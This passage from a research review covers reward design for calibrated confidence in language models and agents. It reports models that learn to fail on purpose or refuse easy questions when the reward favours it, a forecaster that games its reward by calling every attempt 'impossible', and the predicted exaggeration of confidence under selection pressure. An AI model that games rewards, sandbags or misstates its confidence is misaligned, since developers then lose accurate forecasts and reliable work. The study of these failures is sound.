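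|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty lowered the calibration error on maths problems from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was close to 73% with or without the penalty. The improvement was smaller on subjects the model hadn't trained on, where the error was still large at 0.21.

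The reward caused most of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues only prompted the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

A separate model that only judged the answers had a higher AUROC on maths than the model that judged its own work (0.78 compared with 0.67), but a lower one on other subjects (0.55 compared with 0.60). A developer who uses a separate model to forecast success may therefore get better forecasts on familiar work and worse ones elsewhere.

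These results only partly support the idea that training for correct answers makes models overconfident. The model trained this way was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is the error it would have if it always claimed 100% confidence, so it claimed close to 100% on nearly everything. But the untrained model's error was larger on the same questions, because its confidence was just as high and it was wrong more often. Training for correctness made calibration worse only on other subjects.

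The effect also depends on which tool the model uses. *The Confidence Dichotomy* looked at questions that a small model got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, the model's average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% without tools and 95% after training with web search. On a set of maths problems, its average confidence fell from 97% to 89% after training with a code interpreter. The paper's explanation is that faulty code produces error messages, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

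### When failing on purpose pays

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to fail deliberately when failing earns more reward than an honest attempt. They trained Qwen2.5-3B under different rewards and compared its accuracy on easy and hard questions. The middle columns of this table give the average reward for an honest attempt, calculated from the formulas. Deliberate failure with 0% confidence earns 0 in every row.

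| Reward | Honest attempt, 30% chance | Honest attempt, 80% chance | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.80 | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.64 | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 0.48 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | −0.31 | 0.30 | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.21 | −0.16 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

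Accuracy collapsed where the theory predicts, and doubling the Brier penalty reduced it proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A developer might prefer that to a confident wrong answer, but the model also stopped answering many easy questions it could have answered.

A faulty reward doesn't always lead to this behaviour. On one set of maths problems, the doubled Brier penalty and the logarithmic penalty each reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another set, accuracy on hard problems was 31.9% with the doubled Brier penalty and 32.3% with a reward for correctness only, although failing many of them would have increased the reward under the doubled penalty. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when models learn to exploit the reward.

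They also worked out general conditions under which a reward favours both honesty and effort. Within those conditions, a developer can penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and the trained models mostly shifted in the intended direction. A heavier penalty on overconfidence could suit somebody who loses more from a failed repair than from an unnecessary review. But a reward that meets the conditions can still reduce accuracy. The reward that penalized overconfidence most heavily lowered accuracy on easy problems in one maths set from 53% to 33%.

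### Agents that search

*The Confidence Dichotomy* tested Damani and colleagues' reward on agents that searched a stored copy of Wikipedia to answer questions, and it worked much less well there. On one set of questions, a 3-billion-parameter agent trained for correctness got 43.1% right. Training with the Brier penalty lowered accuracy to 22.3%, though it also reduced calibration error from 0.53 to 0.09. For a 7-billion-parameter agent, the penalty raised accuracy on the same set from 61.1% to 65.2% but lowered it on unfamiliar questions from 40.7% to 24.4%.

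This seems to contradict the proof that a model never gains by failing. The likely explanation is that the proof assumes a model can state any confidence, while the small agent apparently used only 0% and 100%. Its calibration error and Brier score were identical to three decimal places on all three sets of questions, as happens when an agent uses only those two numbers.

The reward gives an agent like that no reason to try on hard questions. If it has a 30% chance of success, claiming 100% earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. Claiming 0% earns 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, because the penalty on a right answer cancels the point for correctness. So the agent does best to claim 0%, and it then gains nothing by finding the answer.

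Training may not correct this by itself. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce during training. If it never outputs 30%, it can't learn that 30% would have received a higher reward.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* instead proposes a reward under which any right answer earns more than any wrong one:

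$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\,[1 - (1-q)^2] & \text{if correct} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

The 3-billion-parameter agent then got 45.5% right, slightly more than with training for correctness only. Its calibration error was 0.30, much lower than 0.53 but still well above the 0.09 of the agent that had stopped trying. The calibration gains persisted when the researchers switched the agents to live web search.

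If the weights *β*₁ and *β*₂ are equal, the new formula is the same as Damani and colleagues' reward with a smaller weight on the Brier penalty, apart from a change of scale. If they differ, an agent no longer maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true chance of success. With *β*₁ twice as large as *β*₂, an agent with a 50% chance of success gets the highest expected reward by saying 67%. The paper also reports results for an agent trained with just the weight on the Brier penalty cut to a third, which got 44.5% right with a calibration error of 0.31. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving correctness more weight.

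Some newer rewards compare answers across questions instead of scoring each confidence estimate separately. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for how many questions it can answer within a given tolerance for error. With this reward, removing the Brier penalty made little difference or helped.

### Forecasting a whole task

An agent doing a long job has to forecast the final result before it knows how its later steps will go. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to do this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated the chance that the whole task would succeed. The training program scored each forecast against the outcome and also rewarded success.

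The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. The agents could have failed on purpose to make the outcome easier to predict, but their success rate stayed at about 20%.

Much of the improvement came from learning that most attempts fail. The agents' average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. They also got better at telling early on which attempts would succeed. Among the 10% of early steps where they were most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

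After training, the agents were better at recognizing which tasks they would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail. This would help a developer decide which tasks to give an agent, but not when to stop a particular run. In a text adventure game, however, the agents also became better at distinguishing failing attempts from successful ones in the first few steps.

Hathidara also trained agents on recorded attempts, using six scoring formulas. All six gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without any score for confidence. The six results were too close to show which formula was best. The formula probably matters less here because the recorded outcomes are fixed, so the agent can't improve its score by failing.

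### Training a cost forecaster

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to make the same forecasts they had asked larger models to make. Partway through a recorded Sokoban puzzle, the model had to give a range for the remaining tokens or answer "impossible". They first used supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers supplied by the researchers.

This raised the model's accuracy at judging whether success was still possible from 25.5% to about 90%. Success was possible in half of the test cases, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The untrained model's much lower score suggests that it often gave no usable answer, and Lin and colleagues think it mainly needed to learn the right format.

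Cost ranges were harder to get right. The untrained model's ranges contained the true cost 10.5% of the time. After supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, they contained it 47% of the time, and their midpoints were typically off by 28%. Training on much wider ranges raised the share containing the true cost to as much as 97%, but the midpoints were then typically off by more than 150%.

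Lin and colleagues conclude that the model lacks the reasoning needed for precise forecasts. Their reward may also be partly responsible, because it doesn't favour ranges that usually contain the answer. A range that contains the true remaining cost *r* earns

$$1.8 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{width of the range}}{r}\right)$$

or 0 if the width exceeds *r*. A range that misses also earns 0. Suppose the remaining cost is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500 tokens. A range from 600 to 1,400 would contain it 80% of the time and earn 0.27 points on average. The best range runs from about 960 to 1,500. It earns 0.54 points, although it contains the true cost only 54% of the time and its midpoint is well above the average cost. A model that knew the odds perfectly would therefore still miss almost half the time under this reward, and its forecasts would look padded.

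Reinforcement learning failed without supervised training first. In two runs, the model learned to call every attempt impossible. Correctly saying "impossible" earned 0.2 points, so always saying it earned 0.1 on average, five times as much as the untrained model's answers. In another run, the model learned to give single numbers instead of ranges, which earned nothing. The model learned to say "impossible" because this was a much easier way to earn reward than giving precise estimates, though a developer who saw only the answers might suspect it of trying to avoid work.

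Results on other tasks varied widely. After training, the models' ranges contained the true value 78.5% of the time for the simulated company's costs and 56.7% of the time for search questions, but never for software repairs, where barely half of the answers followed the required format. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the first.

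For the larger models, which had no such training, the savings from stopping at the first "impossible" also varied by task. Stopping saved the most in the simulated company, 42% to 91% of the tokens in failed runs, but the researchers had deliberately made half of its targets unreachable. On software repairs, it saved 7% to 51%. The researchers questioned each of the five models at 512 points during the repairs, and none answered "impossible" on a repair that went on to succeed.

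### When a new stake appears

Calibration training uses a reward that is highest when the model's estimates are honest. A developer who then uses the model to bid for jobs introduces a different reward, and the estimates may or may not stay honest under it.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves that Damani and colleagues' reward is exactly twice an answer's average score across all approval thresholds from 0% to 100%. At each threshold *t*, the answer scores zero unless the model's confidence reaches *t*. If it does, the answer earns 1 − *t* if it is right and loses *t* if it is wrong.

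In that game, the model benefits from passing a threshold only if its true chance of success is above it. An agent trying to win a contract benefits from passing even when it will probably fail, which never happens in the training. Lovén and Tarkoma's theory predicts that exaggeration will return if developers continue training with an added reward for approval.

The effect of a new stake is harder to predict if it appears only in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites two experiments. In one, a confidence threshold in the prompt had no effect on whether models trained by reinforcement learning with such thresholds answered. In the other, a model trained with different penalties in its prompts responded to them only weakly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, several ordinary models were also unresponsive to penalties.

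If a model doesn't respond to penalties, that is only weak evidence that its estimates will stay honest when it competes to be selected. The ordinary models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment raised their confidence considerably when selection depended on it.

Apparently no one has published a test of whether a model trained for calibration stays honest when a prompt gives it a reason to exaggerate. The two models that Damani and colleagues trained would suit such a test because they differ mainly in whether their confidence was scored during training. The model trained only for correctness has little room to exaggerate, since its stated confidence is already nearly 100%, so the test should also include a reward for doing better than forecast, which either model could earn by understating its chances.

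### Forecasts an agent can make come true

Most of these experiments score answers to questions, where a point for each correct answer is enough to discourage a model from failing on purpose. But an agent that earns a point for a working repair can still prolong the work to match its forecast without losing that point.

Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by training on recorded runs. A developer who does the same must record new runs whenever she retrains the agent that does the work. Otherwise the forecaster learns what an older version of the agent spent.
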